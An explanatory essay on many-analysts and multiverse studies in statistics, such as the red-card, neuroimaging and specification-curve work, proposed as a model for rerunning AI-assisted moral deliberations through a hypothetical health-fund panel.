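# Many-analysts and multiverse studies as a template for rerunning moral deliberation

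## What it would mean to rerun a moral deliberation

A many-analysts study gives several independent teams the same data and the same question, then compares their answers. A multiverse analysis needs only one team, which runs all the defensible analyses of its data (or a large sample of them) and reports every result. Researchers in psychology, neuroimaging and other fields use these designs to find out how much a finding depends on who analysed the data and how. Both designs were developed for statistical findings, but moral conclusions might be testable in the same way, and the growing use of AI systems for advice gives a practical reason to test them.

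Suppose a health fund that cannot treat everyone asks twelve citizens how much priority younger patients should get. They spend a weekend reading a briefing, arguing, and questioning an AI adviser, which suggests principles, describes hard cases and answers objections. They reach a conclusion and can give reasons for it, which may be good ones. But they cannot tell from a single deliberation how much their conclusion would have differed with another adviser, or with the same adviser raising its arguments in another order. Experiments suggest that people defer to AI advice on moral questions, so the difference could be large.

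### Estimates, errors and forks

Statisticians have long faced a version of this problem, and their vocabulary is useful here. An *estimate* is a figure calculated from data that stands in for a quantity nobody can observe directly. If a survey asks 400 randomly chosen people to rate something from 0 to 100, the average of their answers is an estimate of the average in the whole population. It will be somewhat off, and the part of the gap that comes from which 400 people happened to be chosen is *sampling error*. The *standard error* is the typical size of that error. For a simple average, it equals the standard deviation of the answers (how widely they scatter) divided by the square root of the number of people, s/√n. With a standard deviation of 20 and 400 respondents, that is 20/√400, or one point. Four times as many respondents would halve it.

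That formula doesn't include the analyst, yet analysts have considerable freedom to analyse the same data in different defensible ways. This freedom is called *analytic flexibility*. *The multiplicity of analysis strategies jeopardizes replicability* (Hoffmann, Schönbrodt and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a study of whether eating meat raises the risk of colorectal cancer. "Meat" could mean all meat, red meat or processed meat. The disease could be colon cancer, rectal cancer or both. The analyst must also decide whether to adjust for each of body mass index, smoking, physical activity, social position, alcohol, and fruit and vegetables. Each such choice is a *fork*, and one complete path through all the forks is a *specification*. These forks give 3 × 3 × 2⁶ = 576 specifications, even before the analyst chooses an estimation method. A referee would reject some of them, but many would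 remain, and their results could differ.

Hoffmann and colleagues point out that the confidence interval, the usual published margin of uncertainty, typically covers sampling error but not the uncertainty that comes from analysts' choices. They add that this omission matters more as datasets grow. A very large administrative database has almost no sampling error, but analysts still have just as many choices to make. In the best-known demonstration of how these choices affect results, 29 teams used the same football dataset to test whether referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, and their results varied widely.

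It is tempting to think that analytic flexibility only troubles researchers who go hunting for a publishable result. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that honest analysts who run a single test face it too. Their target is the p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were really no effect; by convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant. Write *y* for the data, *T* for the test and *φ* for all the choices about whom to exclude, how to code the answers and which comparison to make. Leaving aside the trivial case where only one test is possible, an analyst might do any of the following:

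- compute *T(y; φ)*, with *φ* fixed before seeing the data;
- compute *T(y; φ(y))*, a single test, but one whose details depend on how the data turned out;
- compute many tests and report the best, *T(y; φ_best(y))*, which people call fishing or p-hacking.

Gelman and Loken think that researchers mostly compute *T(y; φ(y))*, a single test chosen in light of the data. When critics object, the researchers hear an accusation of fishing, truthfully deny it, and conclude that their p-values are sound. That conclusion does not follow, because a p-value depends on what would have happened across all the datasets that might have come up, including which tests the analyst would have run on them.

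In their invented example, a researcher suspects that Democrats do better on a maths test when the questions concern health care, and Republicans when they concern the military. The researcher could explain the pattern if it appeared only among men, who might be more ideological, or only among women, who might be more sensitive to context. There are also different ways to divide the seven-point scale of party identification, and independents can be kept or dropped. After looking at the data, the researcher runs the one comparison that seems to make sense, without ever feeling that they are making a choice.

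Gelman and Loken also found two real papers that come close to showing the same analysis choice made in two different ways. In 2013 two teams published studies in the same psychology journal on how the menstrual cycle affects behaviour. Beall and Tracy studied the wearing of red or pink, and compared days 6–14 of the cycle with all other days. Durante and colleagues studied political preferences, and compared days 7–14 with days 17–25, leaving out the rest. Beall and Tracy reported an effect across women generally, while Durante and colleagues reported an effect that ran in opposite directions for single and married women. Each team found statistical significance with its own rules, and Beall and Tracy defended theirs as standard practice in the field. Gelman and Loken accept that neither team necessarily fished for significant results. They still doubt both findings, partly because the samples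 were small and the measurements noisy, and they say that flexibility in the analysis would matter much less if the effects were large and well measured.

Their argument is about what the same analyst would have done with different data. A many-analysts study instead keeps the data fixed and varies the analysts. This difference matters for preregistration, the standard remedy, in which researchers publish *φ* in advance. Preregistration restores the meaning of the p-value, but it doesn't show what a different, equally reasonable *φ* would have given.

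### How a group reaches a moral conclusion

Moral deliberation is deciding what is right by weighing reasons, alone or with others. Most moral philosophers recognise *reflective equilibrium*, which John Rawls proposed in 1971, as the method for doing this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as adjusting general principles and particular judgements to each other, in the light of argument and theory, until they agree.

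The health fund's citizens might begin with the principle that the fund should save as many years of life as it can. That principle puts a 20-year-old ahead of a 70-year-old, which most of them accept, but it also puts a 65-year-old ahead of a 70-year-old, which several find wrong. They can drop that judgement or change the principle, perhaps to say that everyone has a claim to a reasonable span of life and that age stops mattering beyond it. The new principle has consequences for other cases, such as a choice between patients aged 20 and 40, so the citizens keep adjusting until none of them sees a conflict worth fixing.

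Rawls required the judgements that go in to be *considered*, meaning that the person making them is reasonably informed, is not frightened or upset, and does not stand to gain from the answer. He also distinguished a narrow version of the method, which tidies up the opinions people already have, from a wide version, which exposes those opinions to rival principles and the arguments for them. Most of the method's defenders favour the wide version. Ideally it takes in every plausible principle and every relevant argument, but Rawls doubted that anyone could do this. A real group therefore works with a selection, and if it has an AI adviser, the adviser does much of the selecting.

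Rawls granted that there may be no unique equilibrium even for one person, and that the "course of reflection itself" may influence the principles a person settles on. There is some evidence for this. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman found that the order and wording of moral problems swayed the judgements of professional philosophers, and that neither reflection nor expertise on the topic reduced the effect. Defenders of reflective equilibrium reply that a careful deliberator can learn about such effects and correct for them. That is partly right, but correcting for a bias requires some idea of its size and direction, which is hard to estimate for someone who has deliberated only once.

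T. M. Scanlon, another defender of reflective equilibrium, suggests that two people who reach different equilibria should trace where they diverged. They should ask whether they started from different judgements, revised them differently, or considered different principles, and whether either of them now regrets a step. This is good advice, but it requires a second equilibrium to compare with the first, which a rerun would provide.

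Some philosophers want deliberation like this on the scale of a civilisation. William MacAskill and Toby Ord have promoted the idea of a "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity, safe from catastrophe, works out what a flourishing society would be before it takes steps it cannot undo. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill now treats it as one version of a broader aim, a society that keeps its options open and is on course for a near-best future. Proposed lengths for the long reflection run from centuries to millions of years. The economist Robin Hanson quotes several of these proposals in Overcoming Bias' *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*. He objects that preventing irreversible change for so long would take something like a world government, and that people who grew up under it might never agree to end it. He allows that slowing change in a few areas for a limited time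 might be possible, so his objection does not rule out the more modest advice to think before irreversible acts. AI advisers would matter on either scale. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes a future in which each person can run billions of simulated reflections from different starting points, and in which people who began with similar values drift far apart, partly because they rely on advisers with different training and personalities. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), Bentham's Bulldog goes further and proposes giving most high-stakes decisions to AI systems whose values change as they reflect. If the choice of adviser determines the conclusion of a reflection, an irreversible decision could depend on which company's product somebody happened to pick.

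### Where the analogy holds and where it strains

The parts of a data analysis and of a group deliberation line up roughly as follows.

| In data analysis | In moral deliberation |
|---|---|
| Dataset | Shared briefing |
| Analyst or team | Deliberating group |
| Analytic fork | Choice of adviser, framing or order of arguments |
| Estimate | Conclusion |

The shared briefing saves time and keeps the facts the same from group to group. This matters because, as Forethought notes in the same 2025 essay, much apparent moral disagreement is really disagreement about facts. Two groups that agree on every moral point could still rate priority differently if they have different beliefs about how long older patients survive treatment. The adviser is listed with the forks because an organiser can choose it or assign it at random, but it is also partly an analyst if it does some of the group's analysis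 by proposing principles and picking test cases.

Gelman and Loken's point about honest analysts also applies well to deliberation, where nearly every step depends on what came before. Somebody mentions a grandmother, the group asks the adviser about dementia, the adviser describes a case, and a principle that would have sounded odd an hour earlier now seems obvious. Nobody has tried several routes and picked the conclusion they preferred. It would be sensible for organisers to fix the adviser, the framing and the order of arguments beforehand, so that they couldn't keep adjusting them until they liked the answer. But, like preregistration, this wouldn't show them where the other paths would have led. The p-value has no counterpart here, because a deliberating group doesn't test its conclusion against the possibility of no effect.

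The analogy is imperfect in two ways. One is that people remember earlier deliberations. Analysing a dataset does not change it, and a new team can open it without knowing what earlier teams found, but people cannot return to the state they were in before they deliberated. If the fund's twelve citizens meet again with a new adviser, they bring their old arguments and perhaps a wish to look consistent, so their second conclusion is not independent of their first. This influence of an earlier deliberation on later judgement is called *carryover*. Fresh citizens avoid it, but then both the people and the adviser change, and one comparison between two groups cannot separate their effects.

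The other strain is that there may be no true value to estimate. Analysts who disagree about meat and cancer can at least suppose that eating a given amount of a given meat has some definite effect on the risk of a given disease. For the health fund's question, people dispute whether a correct answer exists. (The contrast isn't perfectly clean, since an analyst who studies colon cancer and one who studies all colorectal cancer are estimating different things.) A moral realist, who holds that moral questions have answers independent of what anyone thinks, can treat differing conclusions as errors in estimating the right answer. On the subjectivist view that Forethought discusses, the right answer for a person is whatever that person would favour after some idealised reflection. People could then reason without mistakes and still reach different conclusions, because they weigh intuition against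 simplicity differently or find different arguments persuasive. The existence of different conclusions would not decide between these views, because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, moral facts could stay fixed while people's equilibria change.

A rerun is still useful to the fund, whether or not there are moral truths, because the fund can learn whether its answer came from the citizens' reasons or from a choice of software. But the result needs more careful interpretation than a disagreement over a dataset does.

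### The running example: twenty-four groups and a health fund

Suppose the fund expands its panel into a study, recruiting 288 citizens and dividing them into twenty-four groups of twelve. Every group receives the same briefing and works with an AI adviser. The groups consider the earlier question of how much priority younger patients should get when the fund cannot treat everyone. Each group ends with a rating from 0 to 100, where 0 means that age should make no difference and 100 means that a younger patient should always come before an older one. The study and any figures attached to it are hypothetical.

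A *run* is one group's complete deliberation, from briefing to rating, and a *rerun* is another group's deliberation on the same question. The *spread* is the variation in ratings across runs. If the groups' ratings were within a few points of each other, the fund could report their conclusion with more confidence than a single panel would allow, though the agreement might only mean that all the advisers leaned the same way. If the ratings varied widely, the fund would need to know why. Some of the spread might be an *adviser effect*, caused by which AI adviser a group had. Some might be *process noise*, caused by features of a run that give no reason for its conclusion, such as who spoke first. And some might come from the citizens themselves, since one group of twelve may care more about a fair span of life than another.

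## What happens when many teams analyse the same data

The fund's study borrows its design from many-analysts studies, whose organisers follow much the same steps in every field:

1. Fix one question and one dataset.
2. Recruit analysts, usually through an open call, to work alone or in teams.
3. Keep the teams apart, so that nobody sees another team's result before submitting their own.
4. Collect each team's result, with its code and a description of its choices.
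5. Convert the results to a common scale, because one team may report a difference between averages and another a ratio.
6. Compare the converted results, and check whether the teams' methods, expertise or prior beliefs account for the differences.

All the teams start from the same data, so differences between their results can't come from sampling different people, though they can come from excluding different people. The conversion in step 5 relies on assumptions that don't hold for every analysis, so part of the measured variation may come from the organisers' conversion and not from the teams.

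### Twenty-nine teams and a football dataset

In *Many analysts, one dataset*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked whether referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. Their data covered 2,053 players from the top men's divisions of England, Germany, France and Spain, and the 3,147 referees those players had played under in their careers. Each of the 146,028 rows paired one player with one referee and recorded how many matches they had shared and how many red cards the player had received from that referee. Two raters who did not know the research question scored the players' skin tone from photographs on a five-point scale.

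The analysts had many decisions to make, because some referees are stricter than others, defenders may foul more than strikers, and leagues may differ in both their refereeing and their mix of players. Twenty-nine teams, with 61 analysts between them, completed the project. After a first round, each team received comments on its method from about five others, who did not know its result, and could then revise. If anything, this should have made the methods more alike, but the final analyses still used 21 different combinations of covariates, the other factors that an analysis adjusts for. Every team took account of the number of matches, but the only other covariate that more than half of them used was the player's position.

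The organisers converted the results to odds ratios, which here compare the odds of a red card at the darkest end of the skin-tone scale with the odds at the lightest end. A value of 1 means no difference. The teams' estimates ran from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Suppose that players with the lightest skin received 4 red cards per 1,000 matches. The lowest estimate would then imply 3.6 for players with the darkest skin, the median 5.2, and the highest 11.6. Twenty teams found a statistically significant positive relationship, nine found no significant relationship, and none found a significant negative one. Most published studies have a single team of analysts. If this study had used just one of the 29 teams, picked at random, it would have had a 31% chance of reporting no significant effect.

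Silberzahn and colleagues found little evidence that prior beliefs, statistical expertise or the quality of the analysis explained why the teams' estimates differed. Before releasing the data, they asked team leaders how likely they thought the hypothesis was, and the answers barely correlated with the eventual estimates (0.14, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The nine teams with the most statistical expertise had a median odds ratio of 1.39, against 1.30 for the rest, but their estimates varied about as much. Analyses that other teams had rated highly had a median of 1.31, and lower-rated ones 1.28. With only 29 teams, these are weak tests. The confidence interval for the correlation with prior beliefs ran from −0.25 to 0.49, so a moderate link is possible.

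The result on peer ratings can also be disputed. Kummerfeld and Jones (2023), in *One data set, many analysts*, argue that some of the variation in many-analysts studies comes from pitfalls that analysts could avoid. They found that the red-card analyses that peers had more confidence in gave more similar results, as Kowall, Ahrenfeldt and colleagues note in *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease* (2025), whereas Silberzahn and colleagues had reported similar variation among high-rated and low-rated analyses. Poor work may explain some of the variation, but it seems safest to conclude that it does not explain all of it.

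The teams themselves could not always agree on what counted as poor work. Ten of them had adjusted for a player's club or league, but the dataset recorded these only at the time of collection, while the red cards went back over whole careers. The organisers asked the ten teams to rerun their analyses without those covariates, then let each team choose which version to keep. One co-author, D. Molden, objected strongly. With 150 to 200 players moving in each league every year, he thought that using the covariates was a plain mistake and not a defensible choice. (Some sociologists have since blamed the variation on the wording of the question.)

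### Similar brain maps, different verdicts

Analysts have even more choices to make with brain imaging data. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the same functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scans, which track blood flow as a sign of brain activity. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* reports that the scans came from 108 people making decisions under risk. For each of nine hypotheses, the teams answered yes or no to whether a particular brain region showed significant activity related to a feature of the task.

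No two teams processed the scans in the same way. An average of 20% of the teams disagreed with the majority on each hypothesis, according to a summary from the University of Basel. The maximum possible is 50%, which would be an even split.

The teams agreed more on their statistical maps than on the verdicts they later drew from them. These maps assign every point in the brain a number for the strength of the evidence of activity there. Of the 64 teams whose full maps were compared, 32 had maps that correlated above 0.7 with the average pattern, and only three had maps that correlated below 0.2. But to get a yes-or-no answer from a map, a team has to choose a threshold. Suppose the highest value in a region is 2.8 on one team's map and 2.9 on another's. If the first team counts anything above 2.3 as activity and the second requires 3.1, they will report opposite findings from almost the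 same map. One map can also have higher values than another even when the two are highly correlated, because correlation shows only that they rise and fall in the same places.

University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Gray matter?*, a news article based on an interview with a co-author, confirms that the teams' freedom to choose thresholds made the final maps agree less than the raw ones. The co-author and his colleagues therefore recommend publishing the raw maps too. When the researchers pooled the evidence across teams, however, they found a consensus on which regions were active. Counting only yes and no answers would have partly hidden this consensus.

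### One hundred published claims

The organisers of a single many-analysts study can choose a dataset they expect to cause disagreement, so the studies of football and brain imaging, like the large ones on immigration and finance, might be worst cases. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by taking a stratified random sample of 100 studies, published in 62 journals between 2009 and 2018, to cover the main disciplines. For each study, at least five analysts used the original data to test one claim that the original authors had supported with a statistically significant result. In all, 457 people carried out 504 reanalyses. The project provides the best current estimate of how far ordinary published findings in these fields depend on the analyst.

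Each reanalyst first ran whatever analyses they liked and judged whether the data supported the claim. They then produced a single result to compare with one in the original paper, following a few instructions, such as which cases to exclude. Aczel and colleagues converted these results, where they could, to *Cohen's d*, which measures the difference between two groups in standard deviations. They counted a result as the same if it fell within a narrow band of 0.05 on either side of the original.

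| Result | Share | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Effect size within 0.05 of the original | 34% | 396 effect sizes |
| Effect size within 0.20 of the original | 57% | 396 effect sizes |
| Same conclusion as the original | 74% | 504 reanalyses |
| No effect, or inconclusive | 24% | 504 reanalyses |
| Opposite effect | 2% | 504 reanalyses |
| Every reanalyst upheld the claim | 34% | 100 claims |
| More than half of the reanalysts upheld the claim | 80% | 100 claims |

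A reanalyst can get a different effect size and still think the effect is real, so 74% of reanalyses could reach the same conclusion even though only 34% of effect sizes matched. For example, the median original effect was 0.43, and a reanalyst who found 0.20 instead would fall outside even the wider band but might well uphold the claim.

Although 74% of reanalyses upheld the original claim, only 34% of claims were upheld by every reanalysis, because a single dissenting result prevents unanimity. If each of five reanalysts had an independent 74% chance of upholding a claim, all five would do so only about 22% of the time (0.74⁵). The real figure is higher, which suggests that the dissent was concentrated in the less robust claims. The figure 34% appears twice in the table by coincidence.

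The new estimates also tended to be smaller than the originals, averaging 0.49 compared with 0.73. Aczel and colleagues say that the original authors may have favoured large effects, the reanalysts small ones, or both. The estimates would probably have shrunk somewhat even without bias, because the sample included only claims that were originally statistically significant.

The reanalysts unanimously upheld the claim for nearly half of the experiments but for less than a third of the observational studies, in which researchers record what happens without intervening. Experimenters control how their data arise and usually measure fewer variables, so analysts probably have fewer choices to make. Aczel and colleagues ran no significance tests, so they treat this as a hypothesis for future work. They saw no sign that larger samples or more expert reanalysts made the results more robust, though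 most of the reanalysts rated their own expertise highly.

Five analysts per claim are too few to show the full range of defensible results, and these analysts were volunteers who chose which studies to work on. Aczel and colleagues let them read the original paper because hiding its method would often have meant hiding the theory behind the claim. This may have drawn reanalysts towards the original approach and so understated the variation, although researchers also like to say something new, which could have pushed some of them away from it. The sample also left out papers whose data were unavailable or whose results nobody could reproduce with the original method. This probably makes the published literature look more robust than it is.

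### When teams agree

In some many-analysts studies, nearly all the teams agree. Kowall and colleagues mention one in which all but three of 120 teams found a significant correlation between religiosity and well-being. In another study, four teams of very experienced statisticians used quite different methods on two tiny datasets, and all judged the evidence inconclusive.

Kowall and colleagues' own study helps to explain when this happens, although its results at first look like another case of disagreement. They gave 16 groups data from a long-running survey of older people in Europe and Israel, and asked whether marital status influences the incidence of cardiovascular disease. The groups compared people who had never married with married people living with their partner. Their estimates, which were risk ratios or similar measures, ranged from 0.72 (lower risk for the never-married) to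 1.31 (higher risk).

Much of that range came from one choice of study design. Ten groups followed people over time and counted new cases, and got estimates from 0.95 to 1.31. The other six relied wholly or partly on snapshots of who already had the disease, and got estimates from 0.72 to 1.02. When one team changed only this choice, keeping the same covariates, definitions and statistical method, its estimate moved from 1.10 to 0.76. Applying each group's set of covariates to the same follow-up data gave estimates only between 1.10 and 1.16. Never-married men are more likely than married men to die after a heart attack, so a snapshot misses more of them and makes staying single look safer than it is.

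Kowall and colleagues conclude that the groups were trying to estimate different quantities, or *estimands*, and that groups with similar estimands mostly agreed. This is plausible, but "agreed" overstates how close their results were. The three most comparable analyses gave 1.12, 1.19 and 1.31, so the estimated increase in risk ranged from 12% to 31%.

A follow-up to the red-card study supports the same explanation. According to Silberzahn and colleagues, more than 40 analysts tested hypotheses about gender and status in intellectual debates, and also had to choose how to measure these concepts. Academic status, for instance, could mean citations, job rank or the standing of someone's university. The analysts' results varied even more than the red-card estimates, and some found significant effects in opposite directions for the same hypothesis.

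The quality of the data also seems to matter. In *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, Yücel, Luke and colleagues (2025) had 38 teams analyse data from functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which uses light to measure changes in the brain's blood. Again, no two teams used the same method. At least 80% of teams agreed on five of the seven hypotheses about a group of participants. They agreed less about individual participants, where there is no averaging to smooth out the noise, and less still when a participant's signal was poor. When asked whether left-hand finger tapping produced a response in the expected part of the brain, an average of 52% of teams gave the expected answer for participants with clean signals, against 31% for the others.

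Yücel and colleagues also found more agreement among teams that were confident in their skills, and confidence tended to increase with years of fNIRS experience. They suggest that experienced teams may make fewer errors, or may have settled on the same methods. Only fewer errors would make those teams more likely to be right, and they accept that consistent results need not be accurate. Prior knowledge may also have increased agreement. The teams mostly agreed that speech produces a response in a hearing region and that silence produces none in a visual region, as they would expect from the existing literature. But prior knowledge doesn't fully explain the agreement, because only 58% found that speech produced a larger response than noise, which the literature also strongly supports.

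The marriage study is probably the more useful warning for the health fund. If one group takes "priority" to mean going first in the queue and another takes it to mean a larger share of the budget, their ratings could differ even if they agree about everything that matters. The fund would need to define "priority" in the briefing before it could attribute the difference to an adviser.

### Agreement on magnitude, direction and verdict

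Teams that agree on the size of an effect, its direction, or whether to say it exists may still disagree on the other two. The reanalysts in Aczel and colleagues' study often disagreed about size but hardly ever about direction. Kowall and colleagues' groups disagreed about direction as well. Many of the brain-imaging teams had similar maps but still disagreed about whether to say an effect existed.

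In the fund's study, a group's rating is a magnitude. Suppose the fund would change its rules only for a rating above 50. Groups that gave 48 and 52 would reach opposite verdicts despite nearly identical ratings, much like two brain-imaging teams whose results fall just on either side of a threshold. Groups that gave 55 and 95 would reach the same verdict, though the first wants age to count for something and the second wants it to settle nearly every case. If the fund reported only how many groups gave ratings above 50, it would exaggerate the first disagreement and miss the second.

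Direction is harder to judge from these ratings, because every rating above 0 favours younger patients and the groups would appear to agree almost whatever they thought. A group that wanted to put older patients first, perhaps because they had paid into the fund for longest, could not answer below 0. An odds ratio can fall below 1, but the fund's scale has no equivalent. The fund would have to extend the scale below 0 before it could count agreement on direction as a finding. It could also copy Aczel and colleagues by asking each group for a rating and, as a separate task, a recommendation on whether to change the rules.

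## Multiverse and specification-curve analysis

The fund's citizens need a briefing before they can deliberate, and it will probably tell them how much longer younger patients live after treatment than older ones. Suppose an analyst estimates this from the fund's records. She could give the records to many teams, but a multiverse analysis lets her explore the choices on her own:

1. List the forks and the options at each one.
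2. Remove invalid options and impossible combinations.
3. Run every specification that remains, or a large random sample if there are too many.
4. Sort the results by size and plot them, marking the choices behind each result underneath. This plot is the specification curve.
5. Compare the options at each fork to find out which forks move the results.

She starts with three choices. She can use the past ten years of records, or only the past five, when treatments were closer to today's. She can leave out patients who moved away, or include them up to their last appointment. And she can compare patients under 50 with patients over 70 without adjustment, adjust for how severe their disease was, or adjust for both severity and other illnesses. She rejects a colleague's suggestion to also adjust for whether patients were back in hospital within a year, because a return to hospital is partly a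 result of how well the treatment worked. That leaves 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 specifications. The table gives invented results, in extra years of life for the younger patients.

| Adjusted for | 10 years, movers out | 10 years, movers in | 5 years, movers out | 5 years, movers in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.1 | 5.8 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| Severity | 4.4 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Severity and other illnesses | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

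The estimates range from 0.7 to 6.1 years, with a median of 3.9. Younger patients live longer in every specification, but a briefing with only one result could put the gap at eight months or at six years. Nearly all of this variation comes from the adjustments. The average estimate is 5.5 years with no adjustment and 1.3 years with both. Switching from ten years of records to five lowers the average by 0.9 years. The choice about movers shifts it by only three months, which is too little to need debate.

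In *RobustiPy*, which describes software for running multiverses, Valdenegro, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out that ten optional control variables give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 specifications, and twenty give over a million. Instead of running them all, an analyst can run a random sample. If a share *g* of the specifications come close to the truth, a sample of *r* misses all of them with probability at most e^(−rg). With 1% of specifications close to the truth, a sample of 300 would miss them all at most 5% of the time, though the analyst still wouldn't know which of the 300 were close.

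### One survey, 210 datasets

The name "multiverse analysis" comes from *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen and colleagues, 2016). Steegen's team reanalysed data from Durante and colleagues, who had surveyed 275 women and then another 502. Durante's team had reported that on fertile days single women were less religious and less socially conservative, while women in relationships were more religious and more socially conservative. Gelman, a co-author of the reanalysis, and Loken had already questioned the Durante team's choice of cycle days.

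Steegen and colleagues listed five forks. For the days that count as fertile, they took four alternatives from other papers by Durante and her collaborators, so those options are hard to dismiss as unreasonable. Another fork was whether to count women who chose the ambiguous questionnaire answer "dating or involved with only one partner" as single, count them as in a relationship, or leave them out. The other three were how to predict a woman's next period, whether to exclude women with irregular cycles, and whether to exclude women unsure of their dates.

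In the larger survey, these forks gave 5 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 270 combinations, and 210 remained after removing 60 that were inconsistent. Some, for example, used the cycle length a woman reported to predict her next period, but used a cycle length computed from dates to decide whether to exclude her. The smaller survey had 180 combinations, of which 120 were consistent.

| Outcome | Published p-value | Specifications with p < 0.05 |
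|---|---|---|
| Religiosity, smaller survey | 0.012 | 6% |
| Religiosity, larger survey | 0.004 | 42% |
| Social attitudes | 0.001 | 49% |
| Voting preference | 0.004 | 46% |
| Donation preference | 0.002 | 57% |
| Fiscal attitudes | not significant | 8% |

Steegen and colleagues consider the religiosity result from the smaller survey too fragile to take seriously. For results that were significant in about half the specifications, they think the conclusion depends on which options a reader finds more convincing. The result for social attitudes depended most on how to classify women who gave an ambiguous answer about their relationship status. Nearly all the specifications gave a significant result when these women were counted as single, but hardly any did when they were counted as in a relationship.

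This suggests the remedy that Steegen and colleagues call "deflating" the multiverse. A clearer question about relationships would have removed that fork and reduced 210 specifications to 70. A better theory of fertility would have removed other forks, while preregistration would have removed none.

Steegen and colleagues say that a multiverse analysis is not a formal test and sets no threshold for calling a result robust. They suggest averaging the p-values as a first summary, but an average doesn't show how often chance alone would produce a similar set of results.

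### Testing a whole curve

The 210 specifications share most of their data, so when chance makes one significant, it tends to make similar ones significant too. Finding 49% of them significant, when chance alone would make 5% significant on average, is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they were separate tests on separate data, where it would be overwhelming.

If twelve specifications test an effect that is really zero, each at the 5% level, and their results are independent, six or more will be significant in about one dataset in 90,000. If the specifications always agree, all twelve will be significant in one dataset in 20. Real multiverses fall between these extremes, and we can't tell where from the number of significant results alone.

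Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020) addressed this problem in *Specification curve analysis*. They also introduced the sorted plot and set three conditions for including a specification: it must be theoretically justified, statistically valid, and not redundant. Their joint test compares the real curve with curves from data in which the effect is known to be zero:

1. Run every specification on the real data and record one statistic for the whole curve, such as the median estimate or the share of specifications that are significant in the predicted direction.
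2. Make a dataset with no effect. In an experiment, shuffle the labels that record who received which treatment, and leave everything else alone. In other studies, subtract the estimated effect from the outcome, then resample the rows at random with replacement.
3. Run every specification on the new dataset and record the same statistic.
4. Repeat many times. The joint p-value is the share of these no-effect curves whose statistic is at least as extreme as the real one.

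Suppose six of twelve specifications are significant in the real data, and 80 of 1,000 no-effect datasets also produce six or more significant results. The joint p-value is 0.08, so the six significant results are weaker evidence than they look. The comparison accounts for the specifications' tendency to agree, because they overlap as much in the no-effect datasets as in the real data.

The test can also correct for some faulty methods. Simonsohn and colleagues simulated data with no effect and analysed them with five regressions whose assumptions the data violated. Each regression wrongly found an effect more than 40% of the time, but the joint test did so only about 5% of the time. They also applied their method to three published findings from two papers, one on hurricanes with feminine names and one on job applicants with distinctively Black names. They judged one finding robust, one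 weak and one not robust at all.

A significant joint test doesn't show that the effect is the one the researchers had in mind. If patients' income distorts the comparison of young and old, and no specification adjusts for income, the whole curve could be significant because of income rather than age.

### Which forks belong in a multiverse?

The main objection to multiverse analysis is that the result is only as good as the list of forks, which can be too short. In the hurricane study, Simonsohn and colleagues considered six ways to treat extreme storms but kept to the original study's Atlantic hurricanes. They agreed that trying a wider set of storms would be sensible, and adding tropical storms alone would have more than doubled the sample. They left this fork out because few studies can expand their data so easily. That is a fair reason in a demonstration of a method, but it means that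 the curve doesn't show how using a wider set of storms would affect the result.

The list can also be too long. Five forks with two options each give 32 specifications. If one option at each fork is clearly better, only one specification in 32 makes all the right choices, and the other 31 can hide it. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) make this argument in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, and propose sorting decisions into three types:

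- *Type E*, for equivalence. The options measure the same thing about equally well and estimate the same effect with similar precision, so the choice is arbitrary and belongs in the multiverse.
- *Type N*, for non-equivalence. Evidence or theory shows that some options are better, or that the options answer different questions. They should not share a multiverse.
- *Type U*, for uncertainty. The options may well not be equivalent, but nobody knows which is better. The analyst should run a separate multiverse for each and treat the results as exploratory.

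They illustrate the danger with simulated data on 300 people, in which inflammation directly increases depression with a standardised effect of 0.20. Inflammation and depression both cause fatigue. An analyst who doesn't know this might reasonably but mistakenly adjust for fatigue. Among people who are equally tired, those with little inflammation are likely to be more depressed, because something else must explain their tiredness. Adjusting for fatigue therefore creates a negative link between inflammation and depression, which can cancel the real positive one. Statisticians call a common effect of the two variables under study, such as fatigue here, a *collider*.

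Del Giudice and Gangestad first ran every combination of 19 measures of inflammation, four rules for outliers and 16 sets of control variables, half of which included fatigue. The 1,216 estimates ranged from −0.16 to 0.25, with a median of 0.01. Only 27% were significant, some positive and some negative. A reader could easily conclude that the effect was fragile or absent, even though it was real.

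They then kept only options they could justify, and treated fatigue as a Type U decision. This gave two multiverses of six specifications each. Without fatigue, all six estimates were significant and lay between 0.14 and 0.16. They fell short of 0.20 partly because the measures of inflammation were imperfect. With fatigue, the estimates ranged from −0.04 to 0.01 and none was significant. The remaining disagreement was about which causal model was correct, and it could not be settled with this dataset because both models fitted the data equally well.

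The same distinction changes how the fund's analyst should read her twelve results. The choice that mattered most, whether to adjust for illness, may not be arbitrary. The fund needs the unadjusted figures if it wants to know how much longer its younger patients live, and the adjusted ones if it wants to know how much difference age makes between equally ill patients. The median of 3.9 years combines both kinds of figures, so it doesn't answer either question.

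Steegen and colleagues would probably accept much of this, since they also exclude options that are clearly wrong. But they want to include every plausible option, while Del Giudice and Gangestad see little sense in running a specification that the analyst already thinks inferior. A strict rule keeps bad specifications from obscuring real effects, but it also gives researchers more room to exclude results they dislike. Del Giudice and Gangestad reply that researchers must justify each exclusion in detail. Gangestad had a stake in this dispute, because other researchers had used a multiverse to challenge his team's findings on women's preferences for men's bodies. His stake doesn't undermine the simulation, but it shows why it matters who chooses which specifications to exclude.

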